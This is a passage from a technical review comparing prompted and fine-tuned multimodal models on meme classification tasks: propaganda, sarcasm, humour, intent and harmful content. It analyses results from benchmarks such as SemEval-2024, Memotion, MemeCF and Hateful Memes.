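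Mahmoud and Nakov entered GPT-4V, an OpenAI multimodal model from 2023, without any training. Their prompt asked for a description of the meme, then a list of techniques, and finally a verdict. With the name BERTastic, their system had the highest average macro-F1 across the four languages. These are some of the results, on a scale of 100:

| Team | English | Arabic | Bulgarian | North Macedonian | Average |
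|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTastic (zero-shot) | 71.6 | 60.3 | 66.2 | 68.6 | 66.7 |
| BCAmirs | 80.3 | 61.5 | 64.7 | 56.1 | 65.7 |
| LMEME | 81.0 | 36.2 | 67.1 | 59.1 | 60.9 |
| SheffieldVeraAI (few-shot) | 64.2 | 61.0 | 53.6 | 45.8 | 56.2 |
| DUTIR938 | 80.9 | 46.9 | 43.4 | 46.9 | 54.5 |

GPT-4V's narrow lead on average comes from the North Macedonian memes, where it scored more than 12 points above BCAmirs. On English, where the other teams had suitable training data, eleven teams beat it, and it scored more than nine points below the best system.

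No system had labelled examples in the three other languages. The contest therefore compared prompting with training on a different language, which is a weaker form of fine-tuning than most studies use. A model trained on English memes may have learned that certain American politicians or slogans are associated with propaganda, which is of little use for classifying a Bulgarian meme.

The mix of labels also differed between the test sets. The official baseline appears to give every meme the same label, and its scores imply that the two classes are split about one to two in the English test set but one to nine in the North Macedonian one. A model that has learned how common propaganda is in the English memes would therefore have the wrong base rate for the North Macedonian ones. DUTIR938, nearly the best team on English, scored 46.9 on North Macedonian memes, about the same as always choosing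 the more common label (47.4).

The same calculation is a reason for caution about GPT-4V's lead. The North Macedonian test had 100 memes, so the rarer class had only about ten, yet that class counts for half of the macro-F1. One more correct answer among those ten can raise the score by about three points, which is more than GPT-4V's 2.6-point lead over the next team, MemeSifters.

Mahmoud and Nakov also compared prompting with training on the contest's development memes. On the yes-or-no question, GPT-4V scored 75.1 and the best of three simple classifiers trained on CLIP features scored 71.9. On naming the techniques, GPT-4V had a hierarchical F1 of 52.6, while a trained classifier that used GPT-4V's description of the meme as one of its inputs had 67.8. GPT-4V's descriptions were evidently useful, but it needed the trained classifier to turn them into the contest's labels.

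*SheffieldVeraAI at SemEval-2024 Task 4* (Grimshaw, Bontcheva and Song, 2024) compared prompting with fine-tuning for LLaVA. The model did best with a few labelled examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. With machine translation added, it came second on Arabic. On English, however, it was about 17 points behind the best team. Several other teams reached 80 with the same English training data, so the advantage of prompting probably reflects how the team fine-tuned LLaVA more than a weakness of fine-tuning in general.

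Fine-tuning in English doesn't always harm performance in other languages. Roll and Graham (2024), in *GreyBox at SemEval-2024 Task 4*, used only the text of the memes, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on English examples, and tested it on machine translations into many other languages. Fine-tuning made the model better at naming techniques in most of these languages. Without it, GPT-3.5 and two open models had averaged 0.276 even in English, below the official baseline of 0.358, mainly because they listed far too many techniques.

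But translated memes keep their original jokes, politicians and mix of labels. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did much worse on memes originally made in other languages, scoring 0.476 on Bulgarian and 0.434 on North Macedonian, against 0.670 on English. Unfamiliar content may therefore be a bigger problem for a trained model than an unfamiliar language, although these scores aren't enough to fully separate the two.

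### The same comparison without pictures

Studies of text alone can show whether the advantage of training depends on images. Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026), in *ProBel*, tested models on Arabic and English news sentences and social media posts. As in SemEval, a text counts as propaganda if annotators found at least one technique in it. These are the macro-F1 scores for the yes-or-no label:

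| Model | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the same answer | 0.380 | 0.419 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 0.672 | 0.437 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.439 | 0.683 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.646 | 0.657 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on both languages | 0.763 | 0.735 |

The fine-tuned model led the best prompted model by 0.09 in Arabic and 0.05 in English, so fine-tuning still helps when there is no image. These gaps are much smaller than the gap on four-label ArMeme. They also depend on choosing the best prompted model for each language after seeing the results, because each of the two small prompted models did well in one language and poorly in the other.

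Fine-tuning on Arabic alone also improved results in English, but across the study's five tasks, a model fine-tuned only on English did worse in Arabic than it had without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could also lower scores on another test set in the same language. Training on a larger English collection raised a model's macro-F1 from 0.582 to 0.711 on the new test set but lowered it from 0.641 to 0.593 on the older one. Training on several tasks and both languages avoided this drop, with scores of 0.735 on the new set and 0.685 on the older one.

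*Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison that uses ten datasets in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Bulgarian. None of the datasets has propaganda labels, but they cover related categories: extremely one-sided news, fake news, the political leaning of articles, and harmful tweets about COVID-19. The researchers prompted three open models, each with 12 billion parameters or fewer, in several ways. They also fine-tuned these models and several smaller text classifiers.

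Fine-tuned language models did better than prompted ones in 28 of 33 cases, but the gap varied widely. The two were nearly tied at detecting extreme one-sidedness in full-length news articles. A prompted model reached a weighted F1 of 0.810 when given a codebook, a detailed set of written rules and examples that a political scientist had helped to prepare. The best fine-tuned language model reached 0.820, and RoBERTa-large, a much smaller text classifier, reached 0.865.

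Prompting did far worse on political leaning. On Qbias, a dataset of articles labelled left, centre or right, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.416 with chain-of-thought and 0.781 after fine-tuning. The codebook generally lowered scores on this task. Rules can describe one-sided writing because it is visible in the text, but the leaning of a fairly neutral article may depend on subtler habits that are easier to learn from thousands of examples. A fine-tuned model may also recognise topics or house styles that happen to go with one side.

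Maggini and colleagues did not test larger or commercial models, so their results don't show how much a frontier model would narrow the gap. In *ProBel*, GPT-5 was no better than the best small open model in either language, which suggests that size alone may not help much with these labels.

*Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of labelling English tweets about the Russian invasion of Ukraine. One scheme groups tweets by persuasion technique. The other, which the researchers devised, groups them by the tweet writer's goal, such as shifting blame or confusing and distracting people. Annotators agreed much more on the techniques (kappa 0.59) than on the goals (0.31).

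The researchers also compared two prompts. The direct prompt asks for one of six broad categories, including "no propaganda". The hierarchical prompt asks the model to choose a specific label first and then the broad category it belongs to. They tested GPT-4.1-nano and three open models with 14 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning on just 210 tweets. The macro-F1 scores below are averages over the four models, calculated from the paper's results:

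| Label scheme | Prompt | Without training | Fine-tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Direct | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Goals | Hierarchical | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Techniques | Direct | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Techniques | Hierarchical | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The choice of prompt can double the apparent benefit of fine-tuning. The hierarchical prompt, which asks for a specific label first, lowered the average score for zero-shot models and raised it for fine-tuned ones. A study using only this prompt would report a gap of about 0.20. Comparing each approach on its better prompt is fairer and gives gaps of 0.11 for goals and 0.15 for techniques.

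The word lists in the error analysis help explain why the hierarchical prompt hurt zero-shot models. These models were very sensitive to words like "Nazi" and "genocide", and often labelled ordinary war reporting as propaganda. Once such a word had led a model to pick a specific technique, the model tended to stay with a propaganda category. Fine-tuned models made this mistake much less often, and their remaining errors were mostly on heated tweets where the right label was less obvious.

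With the direct prompt, fine-tuning lowered the macro-F1 of Microsoft's Phi-4 on the goals scheme from 0.379 to 0.375, although Stähelin and colleagues describe fine-tuning as decisive for every configuration. Small differences like this one mean little because the test set has only 200 tweets and there was only one split. The larger gains are more convincing, especially since 210 examples are far fewer than most of the meme datasets provide.

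## Humour, sarcasm and intent

Annotators can often identify a persuasion technique from a meme's words and picture. To label sarcasm, humour or intent, they depend more on working out why someone posted it.

*Beyond the Literal* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mild example, a cheerful cartoon dog with the caption "another great Monday". To label it sarcastic, an annotator has to know that many people dislike Mondays and conclude that the author means the opposite of the caption. To label the intent, the annotator also has to guess what the author wanted to do, which was probably to complain about work. Even the sentiment label depends on this guess, since the meme is positive if read literally but negative if read as a complaint.

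The inference needed to label humour depends on the dataset. Under PrideMM's rule, a meme about Mondays counts as humorous if its author meant it as a joke, which is fairly clear here. On Memotion's scale, someone who has seen a hundred Monday memes might choose "not funny" and someone else "very funny", and knowing more about the author wouldn't settle which label is right.

The surrounding post can also change a meme's meaning. In an example from *MemeReaCon* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a meme about the difference between a "stack" and a "heap" is about technical terms if it appears in a programming forum, but anywhere else it is about the state of a pile. Most classification datasets leave out the post, so annotators and models have to guess the context.

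### Grades of humour and sarcasm

Memotion has four grades of humour (not funny, funny, very funny and hilarious) and four of sarcasm (not sarcastic, general, twisted meaning and very twisted). Fine-tuned models mostly fail to learn these grades. The macro-F1 scores below come from the appendix to MemeLens, where Shahroor and colleagues report each dataset separately. The text-only model is BERT, the image-only model is a vision transformer, and the last two columns are both Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct.

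| Label set | Text only | Image only | Fine-tuned per dataset | Unified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memotion humour, four grades | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Memotion sarcasm, four grades | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Bengali sarcasm, yes or no | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Bengali vulgarity, yes or no | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| MET-Meme intention, English | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
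| MET-Meme intention, Chinese | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| MET-Meme metaphor, English | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| MET-Meme metaphor, Chinese | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

On Memotion sarcasm, the unified model has an accuracy of 50.1% and a macro-F1 of 0.167. About half of the memes have the label "general", and always predicting that label would give almost exactly these scores. BERT, using only the text, has the same macro-F1 and an accuracy of 50.2%. After training on nearly 4,900 labelled memes, these models had apparently learned little more than which label was most common.

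The humour results look slightly better, but random guessing in proportion to the labels would also score about 0.25. Always answering "funny" would roughly match the fine-tuned model's accuracy of 35.0%. Neither strategy would match both of the model's scores, so it probably learned something, but not much.

Detecting sarcasm in Bengali is a yes-or-no task, and always giving the same answer can't score above 0.50. Both versions of Qwen score 0.66, so they clearly learned to recognise some sarcasm. The dataset's creators had already reached 0.68 in 2023 with a classifier built on CLIP, so the newer and much larger model brought no improvement.

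The fine-tuned Qwen's low score on English intention looks like a failure of training. It scored 0.22 with the picture and the text, while BERT scored 0.35 with the text alone, so the memes contain useful information that Qwen failed to learn. The unified model, trained on all the datasets together, doubled Qwen's score to 0.44, slightly above the earlier best of 0.42. Its training data included about 4,000 Chinese memes with intention labels, which may have helped. On the Chinese memes, it scored 0.52, below the earlier best of 0.55.

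It is much easier for a trained model to detect whether a meme contains a metaphor. This may be partly because the question has only two answers, and partly because the wording often reveals the metaphor. BERT scored 0.84 on the Chinese memes from the text alone. Detecting a metaphor is also a simpler task than interpreting it.

### An average that doesn't match its parts

Shahroor and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.63 for their unified model on humour and sarcasm, compared with 0.46 for per-dataset fine-tuning, and list this category among those with particularly strong gains from unified training. The scores in their appendix don't support this. The category appears to consist of the two Memotion sets and the two Bengali sets in the table above. Per-dataset fine-tuning averages 0.46 on these four, as reported, but the unified model also averages 0.46.

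A different metric wouldn't explain the discrepancy, because even the unified model's accuracies on the four sets average only 0.59. Unless the category contains something else, 0.63 is probably a mistake, and unified training had almost no effect on humour and sarcasm. The model's overall average of 0.625 is the one in the appendix, so this problem doesn't affect it.

The same four sets help explain why prompting scored 0.30 in this category and fine-tuning scored 0.46. If the prompted Qwen did no better on Memotion than a program that always chooses the most common grade, it must have averaged about 0.45 on the two Bengali sets, compared with 0.71 after fine-tuning. Most of the gap would then come from yes-or-no questions about Bengali memes, so Memotion's graded labels are a less likely explanation than they seemed from the category averages.

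### How far annotators can agree

Poor labels may be part of the problem with Memotion. A majority vote among the five crowd workers decided each label. With four grades to choose from, five votes can easily split 2-1-1-1, and then the label reflects the opinion of two people.

The highest score a model could reach depends on how often a different five people would have chosen the same label. The final labels alone are not enough to calculate this, but an invented example shows how low it could be. Suppose 40% of workers would call a meme funny, 25% not funny, 25% very funny and 10% hilarious. "Funny" is the best possible answer, but if five random workers vote and a coin toss settles any tie, it wins only about 49% of the time. Even a model that always gave the best possible answer would therefore be wrong about half the time on memes like this one.

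If many Memotion memes are this ambiguous, 35% accuracy on humour is closer to the highest achievable accuracy than it looks. But real workers may have agreed more than this, and the highest achievable accuracy for sarcasm could be quite different.

*On VLMs for Diverse Tasks in Multimodal Meme Classification* (Gavit, Mazumder and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical near miss in its error analysis. The meme shows a character from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* at a microphone, with a caption calling him a better singer than Justin Bieber. The annotators labelled it "very funny" and the model answered "funny". F1 gives no partial credit for this answer and treats it the same as "not funny".

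Trained annotators who see memes in context can agree quite well about intent. For MemeReaCon, Zhao and colleagues trained six doctoral students on detailed guidelines and showed them each meme with its original Reddit post and the top comment. All six labelled the same 500 posts, and their agreement on the poster's intent was 0.81 by Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement for more than two annotators. The training, the context and the kind of question all differ from Memotion's, so it's hard to know which of them explains the higher agreement.

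### Prompting against fine-tuning on Memotion

Gavit and colleagues tested both approaches on Memotion with four open models: LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2-VL, Llama-3.2-Vision and InstructBLIP. They prompted all four with and without chain-of-thought, and gave LLaVA and Qwen one example per label in some prompts. They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA. They also tried a hybrid in which a multimodal model describes and interprets each meme, and a small text classifier such as BERT learns to label the memes from this text.

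The table gives the best weighted F1 for each approach, out of 100. The first two rows are calculated from the label counts in the paper, assuming that the test memes have the same mix of labels as the whole collection.

| Approach | Humour | Sarcasm | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 18.2 | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| Random guesses in proportion to the labels | 29.0 | 35.3 | 46.1 |
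| Best prompted model | 31.3 | 33.0 | 44.7 |
| Best fine-tuned model | 36.4 | 23.2 | 31.7 |
| Best hybrid | 38.5 | 35.6 | 48.3 |

Fine-tuning beat prompting by five points on humour, while prompting won by 10 points on sarcasm and 13 on sentiment. Gavit and colleagues conclude that prompting handles complex memes better than LoRA fine-tuning does, but both approaches scored lower on sarcasm and sentiment than random guessing would have. Neither had learned to recognise Memotion's sarcasm grades, and prompting may have won only because it chose the common label more often. LLaVA's sarcasm score rose from 13.8 with a plain prompt to 33.0 with examples, close to the 33.6 it would have scored by always answering "general", the common label.

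The hybrid was the best of the three on every label, but it beat random guessing on sarcasm by only 0.3 points. These results are the best from many combinations of models and prompts, so every approach looks somewhat better than it would in a single planned test.

Gavit and colleagues suggest that LoRA did poorly because it changes too few weights. Results on MAMI, the misogyny dataset, make this unlikely. Their fine-tuned Qwen2-VL had a weighted F1 of 61.3, while Shahroor and colleagues used LoRA at the same rank on a newer Qwen model and got 74 for both weighted and macro-F1. Shahroor and colleagues trained for 20 passes through the data, whereas Gavit and colleagues trained for only two. A weak training setup probably explains much of the poor results.

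### Yes-or-no labels

Models do better when they only have to decide whether a meme is sarcastic. The sarcasm test in MemeCF, from *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, has 538 memes, 296 of them sarcastic. The last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracy and F1. They are approximate for the trained models because those models' scores are averages over several runs.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Sarcastic memes found | Other memes flagged |
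|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "sarcastic" | 55.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B, prompted | 61.2% | 96% | 82% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted | 63.8% | 98% | 78% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal, prompted | 66.9% | 79% | 48% |
| BERT, trained on the text alone | 68.6% | 80% | 45% |
| MemePIVOT, trained | 79.2% | 87% | 31% |

Gemma and Qwen labelled nearly everything sarcastic. They may have treated any joke, or any mismatch between picture and caption, as sarcasm. Phi-4 was more selective but still did slightly worse than a text-only classifier.

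On MemeCF's sarcasm label, the trained MemePIVOT beat the best prompted model by 12 points. The two are different models, so training may not explain the whole gap. A better cut-off would not have closed the gap, since Phi-4's AUROC was 72.1 and MemePIVOT's was 85.2. On MemeCF's other two labels, the gap was one point for hate and 24 points for harm.

Intended humour also seems easier to learn than graded humour. *Multimodal Hate, Humor, and Stance Event Detection in Marginalized Sociopolitical Movements* (Thapa, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest on PrideMM at the CASE 2025 workshop. Its tasks included detecting intended humour and stance, meaning whether an image supports, opposes or is neutral towards the Pride movement.

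*Silver@CASE2025* (Mainali, Aryal and Poudel, 2025) reports a macro-F1 of 0.72 on humour with a classifier based on CLIP. Always answering "humorous" would score 0.40, because 342 of the 507 test images have that label. The contest provided about 4,000 training images from PrideMM, fewer than Shahroor and colleagues had for Memotion, so the better result doesn't come from more data. PrideMM's advantages are that five trained annotators labelled each image, the humour question has two possible answers instead of four, and all the images are about one movement.

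Stance was harder to classify than humour. Mainali and colleagues scored 0.59, and the winning team only 0.637. Random guessing among the three labels would score about 0.33. The extra label explains part of the drop, but stance also requires a fairly subtle inference. A rainbow flag appears in many images on both sides, so the classifier has to work out whether the author is celebrating or mocking it. Gurung and Shakya (2025), in *Team MemeMasters@CASE 2025*, found a similar difference with a fine-tuned CLIP model, whose precision was 76% on humour and 60% on stance.

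All of these are trained systems, so they show what a model can learn from PrideMM's labels but not how much worse a prompted model would perform.

Misreading an author's intent also causes errors in hate classification. Amin and colleagues entered a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL in the contest's hate task, and it wrongly flagged as hateful a meme mocking companies' behaviour during awareness campaigns. The model evidently detected the mockery but misidentified its target or motive.

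### Putting the intent into words

A model might interpret a meme correctly without having learned how a dataset distinguishes "general" from "twisted" sarcasm. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the model what the author meant. MemeIntent, a collection of 950 memes from 2024, was an early dataset for describing intent.

MemeReaCon is larger, with 1,565 posts from five Reddit communities. In one of its tasks, a model receives the meme, the post and the comments, and describes the poster's intent. Zhao and colleagues score the description with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words the description shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference. They prompted all the models in the study without training them.

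The small multimodal models did badly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 16.0 out of 100 for intent and InternVL3-8B scored 20.4. Qwen2.5, a text-only model, scored 17.8 without seeing the meme, so the picture seems to have helped Qwen2.5-VL very little.

ROUGE-L understates the models' performance because it measures word overlap. If the reference for the Monday meme is "to complain about going back to work" and a model writes "the poster is fed up that the weekend has ended", the answer is good but shares hardly any words with the reference. Scores were somewhat higher on BERTScore, which compares meanings, at 19.8 for Qwen2.5-VL and 25.6 for InternVL3.

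Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording. *M-QUEST* (De Giorgis, Chen and Ilievski, 2026) has 609 of them about 307 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset. Each meme has a question about whether and why it is toxic, and most have at least one more about an aspect of its interpretation, such as the scene, the background knowledge needed, the emotion or the overall intent.

Qwen3-VL-8B answered 95% of the interpretation questions correctly but only 80% of the toxicity questions, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 95% and 87% correctly. The Qwen models were nearly perfect at describing scenes and visible objects, but weaker on intent and toxicity. Only 35 questions are about intent, so a few lucky guesses could noticeably change the intent result.

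Qwen3-VL-8B also wrote the questions and answers, and people kept only those they found sensible. This may favour Qwen models, yet when Qwen3-VL took the test, it rejected about a fifth of the toxicity answers that it had proposed and people had approved. The published scores contain an error, because Qwen2.5-VL's overall accuracy of 86.4% is lower than its accuracy on either type of question. The difference between interpretation and toxicity is probably too large for the error to explain.

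### Whether understanding improves the label

One M-QUEST example suggests that better interpretation doesn't always lead to better labels. The meme shows a camp with a special area "just for them". Qwen2.5-VL interpreted this as welcoming, while Qwen3-VL identified the irony and explained that the group was being kept apart. Yet Qwen2.5-VL classified toxicity more accurately across the benchmark. A single example can't show much about either model, but this one fits the broader pattern of good interpretation with weaker judgement.

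Gavit and colleagues tested whether Memotion memes with better explanations were more likely to get the right label. They used BERTScore to compare the models' explanations with ones written by GPT-4. Explanations of correctly labelled memes were closer to GPT-4's for sentiment and humour, but there was little difference for sarcasm and offensiveness. One possible reason is that GPT-4 was no better than the models at identifying sarcasm in its explanations. Another is that even a correct explanation doesn't determine which of Memotion's four grades the crowd workers chose.

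Intent Projection, the training method in *Beyond the Literal*, provides the most direct evidence that learning to state intent can help. Zhao and colleagues designed it to stop models from describing what an image shows, such as a cheerful dog, when they should explain what it is meant to convey, such as a complaint.

The system first makes a summary of the picture and a summary of the text, each a list of numbers, and combines them into a third list, c. It then removes everything in c that lies in the directions of the two separate summaries:

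h = (I − P)c

P is the projection onto those two directions, and I leaves c unchanged. In the Monday meme, the happy dog and the happy words should mostly disappear, leaving whatever arises from combining them. Zhao and colleagues claim only that the remainder contains enough of the intended meaning to be useful.

A small classifier also predicts two feelings, the one on the surface and the real one. For the Monday meme these are positive and negative. The language model receives this prediction along with h and the original meme, and writes a literal description, some reasoning about the intent and a final statement of the intent. After ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning uses this reward:

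reward = sim(intent, reference) − λ₁ sim(intent, description) + λ₂ (feelings correct) + λ₃ (format correct)

The function sim measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and the λs are weights. The second term penalises a model for repeating its literal description as the intent. The model generated the reference intents itself using the top Reddit comments, which it isn't given when tested.

On MemeReaCon, ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's ROUGE-L score for intent from 16.0 to 24.2, and the full method raised it to 32.8. Prompted frontier models still did better, with 40.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 44.9 for Gemini 3 Flash. A large model without fine-tuning can therefore explain a meme in words better than a small model fine-tuned for it, although small fine-tuned models did better on most labels.

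Some of these figures need checking. All four zero-shot scores listed for Qwen3-VL-8B on MemeReaCon match, after rounding, those the original benchmark reported for Qwen2.5-VL. The starting score of 16.0 may therefore belong to the older model, in which case part of the improvement is the difference between two generations of Qwen. The 44.9 listed for Gemini 3 Flash is also the figure the paper's introduction gives as the best result from the original benchmark, which tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

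On MMSD2.0, a collection of Twitter posts labelled sarcastic or not, the method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 74.8% to 83.7%, a gain that doesn't depend on MemeReaCon's scores. This is good evidence that a model trained to separate what a post shows from what its author means can also label sarcasm better. But the comparison is with the model before fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from learning to state the intent and how much from fine-tuning in general.

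## Why the two approaches differ

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score for several reasons, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which applies. The model may only have shifted the threshold above which it classifies a meme as harmful. It may have learned what a dataset's annotators meant by the label, begun to detect small but decisive details, or gained background knowledge. Or it may have learned shortcuts, which are patterns in the dataset that predict the label but have nothing to do with harm.

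### The cut-off

A prompted model could rank memes well and still score badly because it flags too few or too many. In an invented test of 200 memes, 60 are harmful. The model flags the 30 memes it scores highest, and 27 of these are harmful, so its precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.45 and its F1 is 0.60. If it flags the top 70 instead, and 48 of those are harmful, precision falls to 0.69 but recall rises to 0.80, so F1 rises to 0.74. The ranking is the same in both cases, and accuracy rises only from 82% to 83%.

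If the cut-off explains the gap, prompted and trained models should have similar AUROCs, because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the memes. We can test this on MemeCF, a dataset with separate labels for hate, harm and sarcasm. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* labelled its memes by comparing the probabilities its multimodal models gave to the permitted answers, which provides continuous scores to rank. The table also gives a rough estimate of the best accuracy each AUROC allows, assuming that the scores of positive and negative memes form two bell curves of equal width.

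| Label | Model | AUROC | Best accuracy to expect | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | LLaVA-1.5-7B, prompted | 68.9 | 64% | 58.6% |
| Hate | Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted | 75.1 | 69% | 68.8% |
| Hate | MemePIVOT, trained | 78.2 | 71% | 71.4% |
| Sarcasm | Phi-4 Multimodal, prompted | 72.1 | 67% | 66.9% |
| Sarcasm | MemePIVOT, trained | 85.2 | 77% | 79.2% |
| Harm | Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted | 64.9 | 61% | 60.3% |
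| Harm | MemePIVOT, trained | 94.3 | 87% | 86.9% |

On harm, Qwen had the best AUROC of the four prompted models. Its accuracy was already about as high as its ranking allows, so any other cut-off would still leave it far below MemePIVOT. On hate, the two models rank examples almost equally well, so there is little gap to explain. Only LLaVA seems to have had a badly placed cut-off, which lowered its accuracy by perhaps five points.

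These scores warrant some caution because the same paper reports an odd, though possible, combination of results. A fine-tuned LLaVA classified 60.0% of PrideMM correctly but had an AUROC of 45.3, which is worse than a random ranking.

An older experiment on the Hateful Memes dataset also suggests that the approaches differ in how well they rank memes. In *Detecting and Correcting Hate Speech in Multimodal Memes*, Van and Wu (2023) prompted a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA for a label and a probability. LLaVA's AUROC on the unseen test set was 64.1, compared with 84.5 for the trained system that won Facebook's contest. Trained systems can have poor cut-offs too. The winner classified 73.2% of the memes correctly, while an entry with a lower AUROC of 81.1 classified 76.5% correctly.

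It isn't known how well the frontier models rank the memes in HarMeme, since they answered only 0 or 1.

### What the annotators meant

If training mainly teaches a model the label convention, a prompted model should improve when given that convention in writing. The guidelines that Pan and colleagues wrote are the best test of this so far. They closed about five-sixths of the gap between prompted Qwen2.5-14B and the fine-tuned LMM-RGCL on HarMeme and all of it on MAMI, but less than half on PrideMM and only about a fifth on Hateful Memes and Harm-P. These shares are rough because the two systems use different base models.

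Despite HarMeme's broad definition of harm, Pan and colleagues found that its "harmful" labels skew strongly towards memes that could hurt Donald Trump's public image. Under their guidelines, the model therefore looks for memes that mock Trump by taking statements out of context, or that portray Joe Biden as childlike or forgetful. Jokes about the pandemic that involve no politician or celebrity may count as harmless. The frontier models were given only a one-sentence definition of harm, so they had little chance of guessing these rules.

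The gap on Harm-P is harder to explain. Several trained systems classify over 90% of it correctly, while Qwen2.5-14B with guidelines gets 65%. Pan and colleagues blame a vague and subjective definition, but if the labels were inconsistent, the trained systems would do badly too. Either the annotators followed patterns that the guidelines miss, or the trained systems are using shortcuts.

The trained systems seem to need a lot of examples to learn what they did from Harm-P, which has 2,939 training memes. MultiOFF, a similar collection about the 2016 American election, has only about 450. LMM-RGCL classified 71.1% of MultiOFF correctly, the same as its base model, Qwen2-VL-7B, with a chain-of-thought prompt and no fine-tuning. The need for many examples may also explain why a handful of labelled examples in the prompt helped so much less than written rules on HarMeme.

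### Small cues

*Small Cues, Big Consequences* proposes that models often miss the one word or symbol that decides a meme's label. In MemeCF's annotations, this cue is in the text for 76% of the memes, in the picture for 19% and in both for 5%. One harmless meme congratulates the reader on having "completed Netflix". According to its annotation, replacing "Netflix" with the name of a religious group would make it harmful.

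The classifiers receive the extracted text as well as the picture, so they usually have the decisive word. Making the suggested edits and checking whether each model's label changes would be a good test, but the paper's experiments use only the original memes. Its main evidence that small cues matter comes from the part of MemePIVOT that matches words to image patches. On HarMeme, adding this part raised F1 slightly, but AUROC fell from 91.4 to 91.1, so the model didn't get better at ranking harmful memes above harmless ones. AUROC rose to 92.9 only with the later additions.

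Missed details also seem to be a minor cause in Pan and colleagues' experiments, where better image descriptions brought no consistent improvement.

Rizwan and colleagues tried to find out which parts of a picture mislead a model. They took 799 memes that LLaVA-1.5-13B had labelled wrongly, divided each into 5 to 12 regions, and ran the model again with one region at a time covered by a white patch. For some memes, covering a distracting region produced the right label. But the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1.0, so each new run could also produce the right label by chance. If that chance were 10% per run, 12 runs would produce the right label at least once 72% of the time. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to run the model equally often on the uncovered meme.

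*FBHM*, a newer benchmark by Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), gives clearer evidence of misreading. It contains 500 base memes that use 25 rhetorical devices, such as sarcasm, coded slurs and distorted lettering, and ten versions of each meme, aimed at ten different groups. Distorted lettering was the largest source of false alarms for Qwen3-VL, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. The distortion garbled the friendly words but left the group's name readable, and the models apparently reacted to the name.

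### Background knowledge

Many memes make sense only to someone who knows a historical event or a stereotype. Mei and colleagues found that their best fine-tuned model, ExPO-HM, still made errors mainly on memes whose meaning takes several steps to work out and memes that require outside knowledge. Xu and colleagues likewise found that most of the errors made by their trained model, ProKDA, involved very indirect memes. In one, the model failed to connect "vegetable soup" with an insult to people with intellectual disabilities.

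In both studies, the less heavily trained baseline also failed on these memes. If both versions of a model lack the relevant fact, its absence can't explain why one scores higher than the other. It more likely explains why even the best systems score well below 100%. A model would also learn little history from a few thousand yes-or-no labels.

ProKDA is a partial exception because its training includes written background explanations. It improved a lot on Hateful Memes, though some of that gain may come from its other training stages. Mei and colleagues suggest retrieving relevant facts and giving them to the model, which would also be a good way to test whether missing knowledge explains the errors. If a prompted model corrects its label once it has the fact, it lacked knowledge, but if it repeats the fact and keeps the wrong label, the problem is its judgement.

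### Seeing, knowing or judging

Models' written explanations give some idea of which of these went wrong, although the evidence is mostly single examples. Van and Wu showed LLaVA a meme of a man and a woman laughing, with a caption about the American crime rate. The model described the picture and read the caption correctly with all three prompts they tried, but it called the meme hateful only when the prompt included a definition of hate and criteria for applying it. The prompt evidently changed how the model judged the meme rather than what it recognised in it.

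*Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, August 2026) reports a larger analysis of this kind. The researchers asked four older models (LLaVA-7B, Qwen2-7B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku) to label each of 500 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset and briefly justify the label. All four missed about half or more of the hateful memes when prompted without examples. The researchers read the justifications and sorted the failures into five kinds: sensitivity to the prompt, right answers for wrong reasons, misread context, overreaction to keywords, and missed coded hate.

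One hateful meme has the caption "family trip in Mexico" over a distressing picture of a family of immigrants. Qwen identified a border agent and people who were probably immigrants at the US-Mexico border, but still found nothing offensive. It failed in judging the meme, since it had identified the main facts. Claude mentioned only a family trip, so it may not have used the picture.

Models could also misclassify the same meme for different reasons. Chowdhury and colleagues say the models missed a cruel joke about a child with cancer because they lacked real-world knowledge. But LLaVA described a man with glasses making a face, which suggests it misread the picture. Qwen identified the joke as being about a child's appearance and called it humorous. It may have missed the illness, or recognised it and misjudged the joke.

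LLaVA and Claude also flagged a harmless meme, apparently because it contained the word "Jewish". GPT-4o mini correctly labelled a racist meme about Black children as hateful, which would count as a success in an accuracy score, but its justification cited the meme's harmless stock phrase as the problem and ignored the racist part.

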